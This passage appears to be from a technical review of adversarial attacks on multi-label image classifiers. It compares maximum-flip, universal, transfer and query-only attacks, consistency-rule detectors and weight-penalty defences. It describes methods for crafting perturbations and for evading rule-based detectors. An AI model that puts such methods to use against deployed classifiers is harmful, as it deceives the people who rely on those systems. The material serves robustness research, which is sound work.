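All the classifiers in these counts are old. ML-LIW dates from 2018, ML-GCN from 2019, and the designs of ASL and Query2Label from 2020 and 2021. Chen and colleagues still used ML-GCN and ML-LIW in 2025. There appears to be no published curve of label flips against budget for a classifier from 2025 or 2026, including the many built on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

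Nobody seems to have measured how many labels a maximum-flip attack would flip on a network built on the vision-language model CLIP with a root mean square change of about one grey level. The closest test is in *JMA*, where flipping 10 of 80 labels on such a network took a change of 1.1 levels. That attack had to flip 10 randomly chosen labels and leave the other 70 alone, which is harder than flipping any 10. Van Thiel's L2 attack on Query2Label could flip any labels, and it flipped 25 with a change of 0.9 levels. If this freedom helps as much on the CLIP network, a maximum-flip attack would flip well over 10 labels there with a change of about one level.

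## What changes without the model's gradients, or with one perturbation for every image?

The maximum-flip results come from white-box attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, in van Thiel's case with MI-FGSM. He says that needing white-box access limits the practical use of his attacks, and he leaves open whether his perturbed images would also fool other models. Nobody appears to have tested this since, so the evidence on attackers with less access comes from studies of attacks with other goals, in most cases changing a few chosen labels.

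### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker can add to any image. The attacker computes it in advance from a set of training images, so attacking a new image takes one addition and no gradients. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) presents universal perturbations that remove a chosen set of labels from any image containing them.

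When a universal perturbation removes "person" from a single-label classifier's output, another class has to replace it, whereas a multi-label classifier can drop "person" and keep "car" without adding a label. An attacker can therefore target any subset of the labels, but each subset would need its own perturbation. With 25 labels, there are more than 53,000 subsets of five.

A maximum-flip attacker would need only one perturbation for the whole classifier, but it could not flip every label in every image. If the logits are linear, adding $r$ changes a label's logit by the same amount, $w \cdot r$, in every image, so the perturbation can't add "car" to images without one and remove it from images with one. Since most labels are absent from most images, the attacker would do best to raise most logits, and the few labels already present would rarely flip.

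For one target set $T$, Mahmood and Elhamifar look for the perturbation $u$ that solves

$$\max_{\|u\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \sum_{k \in T} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_k(x+u)\big] \ -\ \gamma \sum_{q \notin T} \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0, -\tanh(z_q(x)\, z_q(x+u))\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the BCE loss of label $k$ against its true value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The second sum penalises a label outside the target set only if its logit changes sign. Training a separate perturbation for every set this way gives the best results but quickly becomes impractical.

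Their alternative is to learn one perturbation $u_i$ per label, add the ones needed, $u_T = \sum_{i \in T} u_i$, and clip the sum to the budget. With 100 labels, this requires 100 perturbations instead of $2^{100}$.

Adding up perturbations that the attacker has learned separately for each label works badly, because clipping the sum to the budget weakens each one. In the earlier two-pixel example with a budget of 0.6, (0.6, 0.6) flips label $a$ and (0.6, −0.6) flips label $b$. Their sum, (1.2, 0), is clipped to (0.6, 0), which flips neither label. The same happens with real images. Suppose each perturbation moves every colour value by the full budget, up or down, with signs independent of the other perturbations. A label's own perturbation then keeps 50% of its effect in a sum of two, 38% in a sum of five and 18% in a sum of twenty.

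Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore train the perturbations together. Each step adds randomly weighted perturbations for other labels to $u_k$, then adjusts the whole collection so that label $k$ still disappears and labels outside the mixture keep their predictions. They call this version CMLU-β. Another version, CMLU-α, instead searches for the mixture that harms $u_k$ most.

### Results by budget and number of labels

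The first table gives the share of images in which a universal perturbation removes one target label from the ASL classifier on NUS-WIDE.

| Budget | Grey levels | Perturbation trained for that label alone | CMLU-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 63.5% | 38.5% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 94.9% | 84.2% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.07 | 17.9 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Making the perturbations combinable lowers the attack's success rate a lot at small budgets but hardly at all from 0.05 upward. Protecting the other labels also lowers it. At a budget of 0.05, doubling the weight on those labels from 15 to 30 cuts CMLU-β's success rate from 98.5% to 85.5%, while the share of them that flips falls only from 8.3% to 6.6%.

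Mahmood and Elhamifar used 0.05 in their other experiments to keep the changes imperceptible, but it is doubtful that this worked. The average structural similarity between the original and perturbed images was only about 0.67 out of 1, and 0.05 is just above the range in which van Thiel's perturbations probably start to show.

The largest target sets come from 100 labels chosen from the OpenImages dataset. An attack succeeds only if every target label disappears. The last column shows the number of other labels flipped in successful attacks, calculated from the reported share by assuming that it refers to those 100 labels.

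| Target labels | Trained for the exact set | Sum of separately trained perturbations | CMLU-β | Other labels CMLU-β flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 97.9% | 29.6% | 95.8% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 95.2% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 96.3% | 0% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0% | 95.2% | 1.3 |

CMLU-β removes 20 labels almost as reliably as one. CMLU-α, which is designed for the worst mixture, does poorly, removing all 20 labels in only 32% of images.

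The success of CMLU-β at 20 labels is surprising, because each perturbation should keep only about 18% of its effect, equivalent to a budget of 0.009. On NUS-WIDE, a budget of 0.01 removes even a single label in only 38.5% of images. The 20 perturbations probably succeed because each one also lowers the logits of other targets. Training keeps the perturbations orthogonal, but orthogonal perturbations can still lower the same logit. For example, if a logit depends on two pixels, changing either one can lower it.

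The combined perturbation may pick out the 20 targets, or it may suppress nearly everything in the picture. We can't tell which from the small number of side effects, because most of the other 80 labels are absent anyway, and suppressing them changes nothing. Mahmood and Elhamifar make a similar criticism of NAG, a rival method that generates perturbations with a neural network, arguing that it attacks large groups of labels together. With 20 targets, NAG succeeds on 84% of images and flips about 1.5 other labels, only slightly more than CMLU-β's 1.3.

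Tests on NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, with 25 and 40 chosen labels respectively, used up to five targets. CMLU-β again came closest to training for the exact target set, while the simpler methods succeeded less often as the set grew. On ASL for MS-COCO, CMLU-β flips about 3.5 other labels when it removes one target and about 3.4 when it removes five, again counting only the chosen labels. On NUS-WIDE, it flips 1.9 and 1.6.

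### Perturbations made on another model

An attacker who can't inspect the victim's classifier can compute a perturbation on a different one, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the victim's. Mahmood and Elhamifar tried this with ASL and ML-Decoder, a classifier that uses attention to read information from different parts of the image. The table gives CMLU-β's success at a budget of 0.05.

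| Dataset | Surrogate | Victim | 1 target | 3 targets | 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | ASL | ML-Decoder | 89.9% | 78.4% | 75.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | ML-Decoder | ASL | 33.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MS-COCO | ASL | ML-Decoder | 42.9% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| MS-COCO | ML-Decoder | ASL | 64.8% | 34.5% | 21.2% |

CMLU-β removes one label from ASL in 97.6% of NUS-WIDE images when it uses ASL's gradients, but in 33.5% when it uses ML-Decoder's gradients with the same perturbation budget.

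The loss depends strongly on the pair of models. ASL is the better surrogate on NUS-WIDE, and ML-Decoder is better on MS-COCO. Mahmood and Elhamifar conclude that both models often share the directions that remove labels. This conclusion fits the first row of the table but not the second.

Success rates decline from one target to five partly because an attack that removes four of five labels counts as a failure. If each label disappeared independently in 64.8% of images, all five would disappear in only 11%. The actual figure in the last row is 21.2%, so the attack does better on sets of labels than expected from its single-label results. Only the transfer from ML-Decoder to ASL on NUS-WIDE does worse than expected if labels disappeared independently.

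Even these tests assume a well-informed attacker, because both models have the same list of labels and the attacker trains the perturbations on the same dataset. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises most transfer research for assuming knowledge of the victim's training data and labels. An attacker without this knowledge would probably do worse.

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer to victim models that differed in both architecture and data. The attack trains a generator, a network that perturbs any image in one pass, so each image gets its own perturbation without a new search. The generator works under an L-infinity budget and learns from images with several objects.

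GAMA changes the features that the surrogate computes from the image, guided by the vision-language model CLIP, rather than choosing labels to flip. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, CLIP might give "car and bicycle" the lowest score of several descriptions. Training then moves the perturbed image's features toward that description and away from the original image's features. The candidate descriptions combine only labels that occur together in at least one training image.

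Aich and colleagues report that their attack caused about 16% more misclassification than earlier generative attacks in this hardest setting. The earlier attacks do poorly even when trained on images with several objects, which the researchers attribute to training that does not explicitly use the objects' meanings. The 16% figure does not show how many labels flip per image, since the increase could come from a few wrong labels in many images or many wrong labels in a few.

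Later generative attacks have mostly moved further from measuring success by the number of flipped labels. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and *Dual-Flow* (2025) let the attacker choose a target class and count an attack as successful when the victim model ranks that class first. Against a multi-label classifier, an attack could meet this criterion with a single flip, by raising one absent label to the top.

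### Attacks that use only the outputs

If the classifier returns its confidences, an attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the image and recording how the confidences change. According to *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an early method called ZOO needs two queries per colour value for each step. That is about 1.2 million queries per step for an image of 448 by 448 pixels. One of van Thiel's attacks at a budget of 0.048 takes about 123 steps, so running it this way would require about 148 million queries.

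Estimating the gradient from random changes takes fewer queries but is less accurate. An estimate from a thousand random directions has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the true gradient, because the image has 602,112 dimensions. Reza and colleagues use only smooth, low-frequency patterns, which form a much smaller space that still contains useful gradient information. Estimating the gradient of a loss over all 80 labels takes no more queries than estimating it for one label, because each query returns the confidences of all 80.

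GSBA^K searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the classifier's $K$ highest-ranked labels. In a targeted attack, the new top $K$ must be exactly the labels the attacker chose. The definition of success for an untargeted attack is ambiguous, because the printed condition holds as soon as one true label leaves the top $K$, but the function that guides the search is positive only when all of them have left. The researchers tested the attack on the single-label dataset ImageNet and on VOC2012, where their illustrated examples change the top two labels.

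Neither condition measures how many labels flip. In the photograph of the person and the fire hydrant, those two labels rank highest, at 99% each. Raising two absent labels to 99.9% would push both out of the top two but flip only the two new labels, because the classifier would still predict "person" and "fire hydrant". Lowering "person" to 45%, "fire hydrant" to 44% and everything else to below 40% would flip all four predicted labels without changing the top two.

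*Evolutionary Multilabel Adversarial Examples* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses differential evolution instead of gradients. This method keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines them into new ones and retains the better ones. Liu and colleagues credit the complementary mutation operator, a specially designed way of combining candidates, with improving the attack's overall performance.

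The task is harder if the classifier reveals only the labels it predicts. An absent label's confidence can then rise from 1% to 49% without the attacker noticing. In *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels*, Kong, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks under this restriction, and both could hide a single label. The one based on differential evolution needed fewer queries and much smaller perturbations than the other, which they adapted from a boundary attack on single-label classifiers.

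A boundary attack starts from an image that already produces the desired prediction and moves it toward the original. It can start from almost any picture without people to hide "person". It would need an image in which the classifier finds 76 kinds of object but no person, hydrant, umbrella or car to invert the whole prediction for the photograph. Reza and colleagues describe finding a starting point as extremely difficult even when the target is only a chosen set of top-$K$ labels.

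This may help explain why, in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, attacks that relied on the model's outputs alone often hid all labels but were ineffective at inverting every label. Five of their eight attacks used only the predicted labels, and the other three used confidence scores.

### What less access costs at the same budget

The studies define success in ways that rarely allow a direct comparison.

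| Study | What the attacker uses | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| van Thiel | gradients for each image | no fixed target; each flip counts |
| Mahmood and Elhamifar | gradients, but only in advance | all 1 to 20 target labels disappear |
| Aich and colleagues | gradients of another model | the victim misclassifies more |
| Reza and colleagues | confidences | the top $K$ labels change |
| Kong and colleagues | predicted labels | one label disappears |

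Van Thiel's attacks and the universal perturbations use the same norm and similar budgets, but their flip counts measure different things. With a budget of 0.031, van Thiel's attacks flip nearly all 80 of ASL's labels on MS-COCO. With a budget of 0.05, CMLU-β removes five chosen labels and flips three or four of the other 35. Its training penalises every flip outside the target set, so the low count is weak evidence of how many labels a universal perturbation could flip if trained to flip as many as possible.

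The attacks on ML-GCN come closer to showing how much gradients help in flipping very many labels. With gradients, MI-FGSM and ML-CW made this network predict all 80 MS-COCO labels in nearly every image, while the output-only attacks were ineffective at the similar task of inverting every label. However, the two studies did not match their budgets, and both measured success rates instead of flips, so it remains unknown how many more labels an attack can flip with gradients.

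## Can the predicted labels give the attack away?

At a budget of 0.024, SLAM flips 42 labels in the photograph of the person and the fire hydrant, and the distortion is still within the usual range for compressed photographs. The predicted labels are much less convincing, because they include at least 38 kinds of object and the photograph shows only two. The classifier predicted 4 labels before the attack, so at most 4 of the flips can remove a label and at least 38 must add one.

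The same reasoning works for any image. If the classifier predicts $p$ labels and the attack flips $N$ labels, $d$ of them from present to absent, the new list contains $p + N - 2d$ labels. Since $d$ cannot exceed $p$, the list has at least $N - p$ labels.

A defender can use this to limit the damage without examining the pixels. If the system rejects any image with more than $K$ predicted labels, an undetected attack can flip at most $K + p$ labels, by removing all $p$ and adding $K$. A limit of 10 allows at most 14 flips in the photograph, one fewer than SLAM makes at its smallest budget, 0.006. A larger pixel budget does not raise this maximum. However, the system also rejects some genuine pictures of crowded scenes.

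Whether rejecting an image defeats the attack depends on the attacker's goal. A label search of a photo library can't find a picture that has no labels, so an attacker who wants to make the classifier useless still gains something from a rejected image, while one who needs people to believe the false labels gains nothing. Counting flipped labels does not distinguish between these outcomes.

### Rules about which labels go together

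A short list of labels can be absurd too, for example if it contains "car" but not "vehicle". *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector built from rules about such combinations. Its introductory example has four labels and four rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, a vehicle is not an animal, and every image shows at least one of the four labelled things.

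The detector turns each rule into a penalty. For "a cat is an animal", the penalty is

$$F_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - F_{\text{animal}})$$

If the classifier's confidence is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", the penalty is 0.72. Raising "animal" to 0.95 reduces the penalty to 0.045. The detector adds up the weighted penalties and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the detector would reject at most about 10% of unaltered validation images. They also added the total to the training loss of some classifiers so that their predictions would follow the rules more closely.

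A classifier can satisfy if-then rules by predicting no labels. Melacci and colleagues point out that a rule beginning "if cat" holds whenever the classifier predicts no cat. They therefore also require the classifier to predict at least one of the main classes, and give that requirement ten times the weight of an ordinary rule.

Predicting every label also satisfies these if-then rules, which matters more for a maximum-flip attack. If all 80 labels are present, "car" comes with "vehicle" and "cat" comes with "animal". When Liu and colleagues made ML-GCN predict every MS-COCO label, a detector with only such rules would have accepted the result. To catch it, a detector needs rules that forbid certain combinations or a limit on the number of labels.

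Melacci and colleagues tested their detector on three datasets. One contains animal photographs with 33 labels, including species such as "zebra" and features such as "hoofs". The second is CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones, and the third has labels for objects and their parts. Their attack targeted only the main classes, for example by making the classifier label an albatross as an ostrich.

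The table gives the accuracy on the main classes for a classifier trained with the rules. A rejected image counts as correct if it was attacked and as an error if it was clean. The budgets are L2 norms.

| Dataset and budget | Detector | Clean images | Attacker lacks the model and the rules | Attacker has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 0.5 | off | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| | on | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |
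| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | off | 60.0% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| | on | 56.7% | 60.2% | 37.6% |

On the animal photographs, the detector stops nearly every attack by someone who doesn't know the rules, but performance on clean images drops by about six percentage points. The detector helps less on CIFAR-100, where the rules mostly link each class to its broader class. Attacked images often received a wrong class together with the broader class that matches it, which satisfies the rules.

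The detector can still help when some of its rules are missing or wrong. On the animal photographs, removing every rule about mammals and birds weakened it against the uninformed attacker, but it was still better than no detector. With four wrong rules, either added or altered, it kept most of its benefit.

An attacker who knows the rules can add the penalties to the attack's loss. In the albatross example, the total penalty first rises as the prediction changes to "ostrich", then falls below the threshold while the prediction stays "ostrich". At a budget of 0.5, this attack often fails, and accuracy with the detector on is still 60.7%. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that the attack always escapes detection if the budget is large enough.

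Even 60.7% may overstate how well the defence works, because their attack was not the strongest available. Their informed attack reduced accuracy to 56.8% on another of their classifiers, which had a detector and was also trained with the rules. APGD-CE, a stronger single-label attack that ignores the rules, reduced it to 47.8%. Some of the resulting misclassifications were so confident that they satisfied the rules anyway.

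### Changing labels without contradictions

Mahmood and Elhamifar designed their semantic-aware attack so that inconsistent labels would not reveal it. They add labels to the attacker's chosen ones for consistency and call the combined set the consistent target set.

They find the added labels by searching a tree of labels, which they built for two of their three datasets from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. In this tree, a boat is a kind of craft and a craft is a kind of vehicle. To remove "boat", the search first removes any more specific labels below it, then each broader label above it that no other predicted label supports. If the picture shows only a boat, the search also removes "craft" and "vehicle", but if the picture also shows a car, "vehicle" can stay.

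The paper's written definition of consistency is weaker than this. It requires every predicted broad label to have at least one predicted label beneath it, and then repeats that condition in reverse. This would allow "boat" without "vehicle", although the paper presents such cases as a giveaway. The search, however, does remove the labels beneath a target.

As printed, the search follows only labels that the classifier currently predicts, so it works for removals, but a maximum-flip attack mostly adds labels. To keep the labels consistent, the attack would have to add the broader categories of each new label as well. This would require a different search and would often increase the number of flips.

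Once the target set is fixed, the attack has to change those labels without changing the others. The obvious objective to maximise is the loss on the targets minus the loss on the other labels, but these two terms can conflict when labels are correlated. If a classifier has learned that people and bicycles occur together, pixel changes that lower the score for "bicycle" tend to lower the score for "person" too, so the second term opposes them. In most cases on OpenImages, a dataset with 9,600 labels, the gradients of the two terms point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8 or lower.

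An example with two pixels shows how this can stall the attack. Let the gradient of the loss be $g_t = (2, 1)$ for the target labels and $g_o = (4, 1)$ for the other labels. The difference $g_t - g_o$ is $(-2, 0)$, so the attack lowers the first pixel. This protects the other labels but also reduces the loss on the targets, which the attack is supposed to raise.

Mahmood and Elhamifar instead require the other labels' loss to stay the same. To a first approximation, the perturbation must then be at right angles to $g_o$. They take the signs of $g_t$, remove the part that lies along $g_o$ and scale the result to the budget:

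$$e = \epsilon\,\frac{P\,\text{sign}(g_t)}{\|P\,\text{sign}(g_t)\|_\infty}, \qquad P = I - \frac{g_o\, g_o^T}{\|g_o\|_2^2}$$

In the two-pixel case, this gives a step of (−0.25, 1) times $\epsilon$, which raises the targets' loss by $0.5\epsilon$ and leaves the other labels' loss unchanged. An attack that ignored the other labels would step by (1, 1) times $\epsilon$ and raise the targets' loss by $3\epsilon$, six times as much.

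The projection holds constant only the total loss of the other labels. One label's loss can rise while another's falls, so some of these labels may still flip. The attack also uses the projection only when the two gradients conflict strongly, with a cosine of −0.85 or lower between them on OpenImages. Otherwise, it scales the two gradients to the same length and combines them.

In the *Supplementary Material* to their paper, Mahmood and Elhamifar compare the full attack with the two-term loss on the same consistent target sets. On OpenImages, with a budget of 0.05 and five chosen targets, the full attack changed all its targets in 96.5% of images, while the two-term loss did so in 10.1%.

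### Success rates after filtering

In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the share of images in which the attack succeeds, and the second is the share in which it succeeds and the whole prediction is consistent. Each attack has one chosen target and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. Adding broader categories from WordNet brings VOC to 35 labels and NUS-WIDE to 116.

| Classifier and dataset | Attack on the target only | Target changed, others held fixed | Semantic-aware attack |
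|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC | 100% / 75.5% | 99.9% / 68.9% | 100% / 99.4% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 99.7% / 43.5% | 96.4% / 27.4% | 99.2% / 95.8% |
| ASL, VOC | 100% / 52.8% | 100% / 39.7% | 100% / 98.8% |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 100% / 50.0% | 100% / 35.5% | 100% / 96.1% |
| ML-Decoder, VOC | 99.7% / 66.2% | 99.1% / 50.6% | 99.1% / 96.2% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 98.8% / 56.4% | 73.6% / 30.4% | 95.1% / 84.9% |

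Filtering removes between a quarter and a little over half of the simplest attack's successes. Holding the other labels fixed makes an attack easier to detect, because "vehicle" remains when "boat" disappears. The simplest attack sometimes removes both by accident, since the classifier has learned to associate the two labels. Filtering hurts the linear-programming attack MLA-LP far more, reducing its success rate against ASL on VOC from 15.8% to 2.4%.

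These figures come without a false-alarm rate, so they do not show that a detector would work. A classifier can also predict contradictory labels for an unaltered image, and a system that rejected every image with contradictory labels would reject those images too.

The filter can also miss many flips. On OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar tested a version of their attack that changes the consistent target set but does not protect other labels. With five chosen targets, it flips about 0.88% of the unrelated labels, or roughly 84 per image, while the full attack flips about 0.06%, or 6 per image. Yet the two attacks produce consistent successes almost equally often, in 82.1% and 82.0% of images. One likely reason is that the official label hierarchy covers only 600 of the 9,600 labels, so most labels can flip without contradicting it.

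### Systems that return a fixed number of labels

Some systems return the $k$ highest-ranked labels instead of every label above a threshold. The defender then can't detect an attack by counting labels, because the list always has the same length. Flipping many labels may also achieve little, since the same labels can still rank highest.

Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, presented attacks on such systems. Their untargeted attack aims to push the true labels out of the top $k$ with a small L2 perturbation. If $Y$ is the set of true labels and $F_{[k+1]}$ is the confidence ranked just below the list, the attack reduces

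$$\max\big(0,\ \max_{j \in Y} F_j(x+r) - F_{[k+1]}(x+r)\big)$$

This is zero once no true label has higher confidence than the label ranked $k+1$. The researchers replace it with a smoother loss that is easier to optimize with gradient descent.

For lists of three labels, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of VOC2012 images and all MS-COCO images. For lists of ten, it succeeded on 98.3% and 100%, with perturbations only 20 to 24% larger. An attack counts as successful if the list has lost only one true label or more and contains at least one false one. The printed algorithm stops as soon as this happens, so the rates do not show that every true label was removed. The difference between losing one true label and losing all of them matters most on MS-COCO, where the researchers count an average of 3.67 true labels per image.

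The attacker also has to know how long the list of predicted labels is. Hu and colleagues built attacks for lists of three and tested them on longer lists. The success rate fell to 3.6% on VOC2012 and 26.5% on MS-COCO with five labels, and to 0.3% and 3.9% with ten. A label moved just below third place still appears in a longer list.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, consider a defender who monitors the quality of the returned label lists. One common measure is precision at $k$, the share of the returned labels that are true. If an attack pushes out every true label, precision falls to zero and the defender has reason to suspect an attack. The researchers therefore hide only a few chosen labels and move other true labels up to compensate. They call this "measure imperceptibility".

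In their example, the true labels are "cat", "table" and "chair", and the attacker wants to hide "cat". If the system returns two labels, the attack might change the list from "cat, table" to "table, chair". Precision is 100% both times. With $S$ as the set of labels to hide, their loss adds two penalties to a term for the size of the perturbation:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max_{s \in S} F_s - F_{[k+1]}\big) + \max\big(0,\ F_{[k]} - \min_{y \in Y \setminus S} F_y\big)$$

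The first penalty pushes the chosen labels out of the list, and the second pulls the remaining true labels into it.

The trick works only if the image has enough true labels to replace the hidden one. If the system in the example returned three labels, hiding "cat" would reduce precision to two thirds, because a false label would have to take its place. If "cat" were the only true label, precision would fall to zero. VOC2012 images have only 1.43 true labels on average, so many have no replacement. The defender can calculate precision only for images whose true labels are known. Sun and colleagues' method therefore hides the attack from someone who audits the classifier on labelled images, but may not hide it from someone who looks at a single list of predicted labels.

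Su, Wu and Zhu score attacks on ranked lists with graded measures of failure and cost, rather than all-or-nothing ones. Their measures use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. Suppose an attacker wants the list "dog, sofa, bus". An attack that produces "dog, sofa, cat" shares two of four distinct labels with the target, so its index is 0.5. An attack that produces none of the three target labels has an index of 0. An all-or-nothing measure would count both attacks as equal failures.

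### Do more flips make detection easier?

If the detector forbids certain pairs of labels, the number of violations can grow faster than the number of flipped labels. Ten labels that all exclude one another form 45 forbidden pairs, and twenty form 190. Suppose the attack leaves every label at a confidence of 0.51, barely past the threshold, and each forbidden pair adds the product of its two confidences to the penalty. The total penalty is about 12 for ten labels and 49 for twenty, so stopping just past the threshold does little to hide the attack.

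Few pairs of everyday objects exclude each other, though. A kitchen could contain dozens of the 80 MS-COCO objects, so a defender would have to look for unlikely combinations rather than impossible ones. Extra flips can also remove contradictions, as when an attack that adds "car" also adds "vehicle". At a fixed pixel budget, flipping more labels will usually make the list of predicted labels longer, and so make the attack easier to detect by counting them, but it won't necessarily create more contradictions.

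Mahmood and Elhamifar's results for different numbers of targets give a little evidence on this point. At a budget of 0.01, going from one target to two reduced the simplest attack's rate of consistent success by 4 to 12 percentage points on all six combinations of classifier and dataset. Going from two to three raised it slightly on four of the six. These attacks targeted very few labels, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when dozens flip.

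It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often a detector catches a maximum-flip attack. Mahmood and Elhamifar cite Yang and colleagues' work on changing as many labels as possible, but test only attacks on chosen targets. Melacci and colleagues attack only the main classes. A direct test would run an attack such as SLAM at several perturbation budgets, count flips only in images the detector accepts, and report how many clean images the detector rejects.

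The attacker in such a test should also know about the detector. With a limit of 10 predicted labels, the most damaging undetected attack on the photograph would remove all 4 predicted labels and add exactly 10 others. This is harder than flipping 14 freely chosen labels, so a larger pixel budget could still help the attacker reach the limit or choose 10 labels that look plausible together.

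## What makes a classifier lose fewer labels under the same budget?

Checking the predicted labels can catch an attack only after it has flipped them, but a defender can also try to make the labels harder to flip. Classifiers already differ widely in how easily their labels flip. At a budget of 8/255, van Thiel's attacks flip nearly all 80 MS-COCO labels for ASL but only about 39 for Query2Label.

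### A bound from the size of the weights

Yang and colleagues derived a bound that depends on the classifier's errors on clean images, the attacker's budget and the classifier's weights. Their loss is the Euclidean distance between the label scores and the true labels, with each true label written as +1 or −1. If the attack changes an image by at most $\mu$ in the L2 norm, the average worst-case loss on the $n$ training images satisfies

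$$R_{\text{attacked}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i) + C\mu, \qquad C = \max\Big(1,\ \prod_{i} \rho_i\,\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)$$

Layer $i$ has weight matrix $A_i$ and an activation function whose steepest slope is $\rho_i$. The spectral norm $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The proof bounds the perturbation's length layer by layer. The length is at most $\mu$ at the input, and each layer multiplies it by at most $\rho_i\|A_i\|_\sigma$.

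The loss also limits the number of wrong labels. A wrong label's score lies on the wrong side of 0, so it is at least 1 away from its target of +1 or −1. The loss with $k$ wrong labels is therefore at least $\sqrt{k}$. If an image has a clean loss of 1, $C$ is 2 and the budget is 1, the loss under attack is at most $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$, so at most $3^2 = 9$ labels can be wrong.

For a large network, the bound is far too loose to predict how many labels will flip. With 80 labels, it no longer rules out flipping all of them once the clean loss plus $C\mu$ reaches $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9. Since $C$ is never below 1, an L2 budget of 9 makes the bound useless for any network. In real networks, $C$ can be enormous because it covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can. If each of 50 layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5, $C$ is over 600 million.

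A smaller $C$ does not always mean fewer flips either. Halving every weight and bias in the final layer halves the product of the norms but doesn't move any decision boundary, so the same perturbations flip the same labels. It also usually moves the scores further from +1 and −1, which raises the clean loss.

A second part of the bound concerns new images. The expected loss can exceed the loss on the training images by several terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a linear classifier, one of them is

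$$96\sqrt{\frac{\mu_x \Lambda R\,(1 + \mu_x \Lambda)}{n}}$$

where $\mu_x$ is the largest norm of an input, $\Lambda$ limits the spectral norm of the weights and $R$ is their rank. A weight matrix of rank $R$ computes all the label scores from only $R$ numbers. For a deep network, the corresponding term adds up the ranks of the layers.

This part is loose too. Another of its terms is $12C\sqrt{\pi}(m + 2\mu_x)/\sqrt{n}$. The researchers trained on half of VOC2012, about 8,560 images with 20 labels, so this term is at least 4.6 even if we set the norm of the images to zero. That is already more than the loss of a classifier that gets all 20 labels slightly wrong, which is about 4.5.

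The rank terms in the bound do not depend on the attacker's budget and remain even when there is no attack. The bound therefore suggests that a low-rank classifier performs more similarly on training and new images, not that its scores change less when an image is perturbed.

### Low-rank weights and adversarial training

Yang and colleagues tested two defences suggested by the bound. The first penalises the nuclear norm of the weights during training. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank, so the penalty tends to reduce both. The second defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and trains the classifier to give the perturbed versions their correct labels.

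The researchers trained classifiers with each defence alone, with both, and with neither, then used GASE to estimate the number of flipped labels. They used linear classifiers for the stalking apps and proteins, and Inception-V3 networks for VOC2012 and the satellite pictures. They penalised only the final layer of the networks.

On all four datasets, the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty affected the number of flipped labels much more than adversarial training did. Adversarial training alone made little difference, but the fewest labels flipped when the two were combined. A strong penalty clearly reduced accuracy on clean data, while adversarial training hardly changed it.

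The table combines the flips reported in the 2021 follow-up by Yang and colleagues with the clean scores from the original study. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Each pair lists micro F1, which pools all the labels, and then macro F1, which averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The L2 budgets are 0.5 for the apps, 10 for VOC2012 and 2 for the satellite pictures.

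| Penalty weight | Apps: flips of 16 | Clean F1 | VOC2012: flips of 20 | Clean F1 | Satellite: flips of 17 | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 10.8 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.82 / 0.36 |
| 0.0001 | 10.8 | 0.76 / 0.65 | 10.1 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 12.2 | 0.82 / 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 9.3 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 11.6 | 0.82 / 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.60 / 0.34 | 8.5 | 0.82 / 0.71 | 10.5 | 0.82 / 0.35 |
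| 0.1 | – | 0.47 / 0.11 | 4.9 | 0.60 / 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.70 / 0.19 |

For the apps, a penalty weight of 0.001 halves the number of flips and barely reduces accuracy. For the image networks, a weight of 0.01 removes about a fifth of the flips with almost no loss of accuracy, but the weight that roughly halves them leaves the classifier nearly useless. Its macro F1 on VOC2012 is 0.14, about what a classifier would score if it recognised 3 of the 20 labels perfectly and never recognised the rest. The penalty may work better for the apps because it covers the whole of their linear classifier, but only the last layer of a network.

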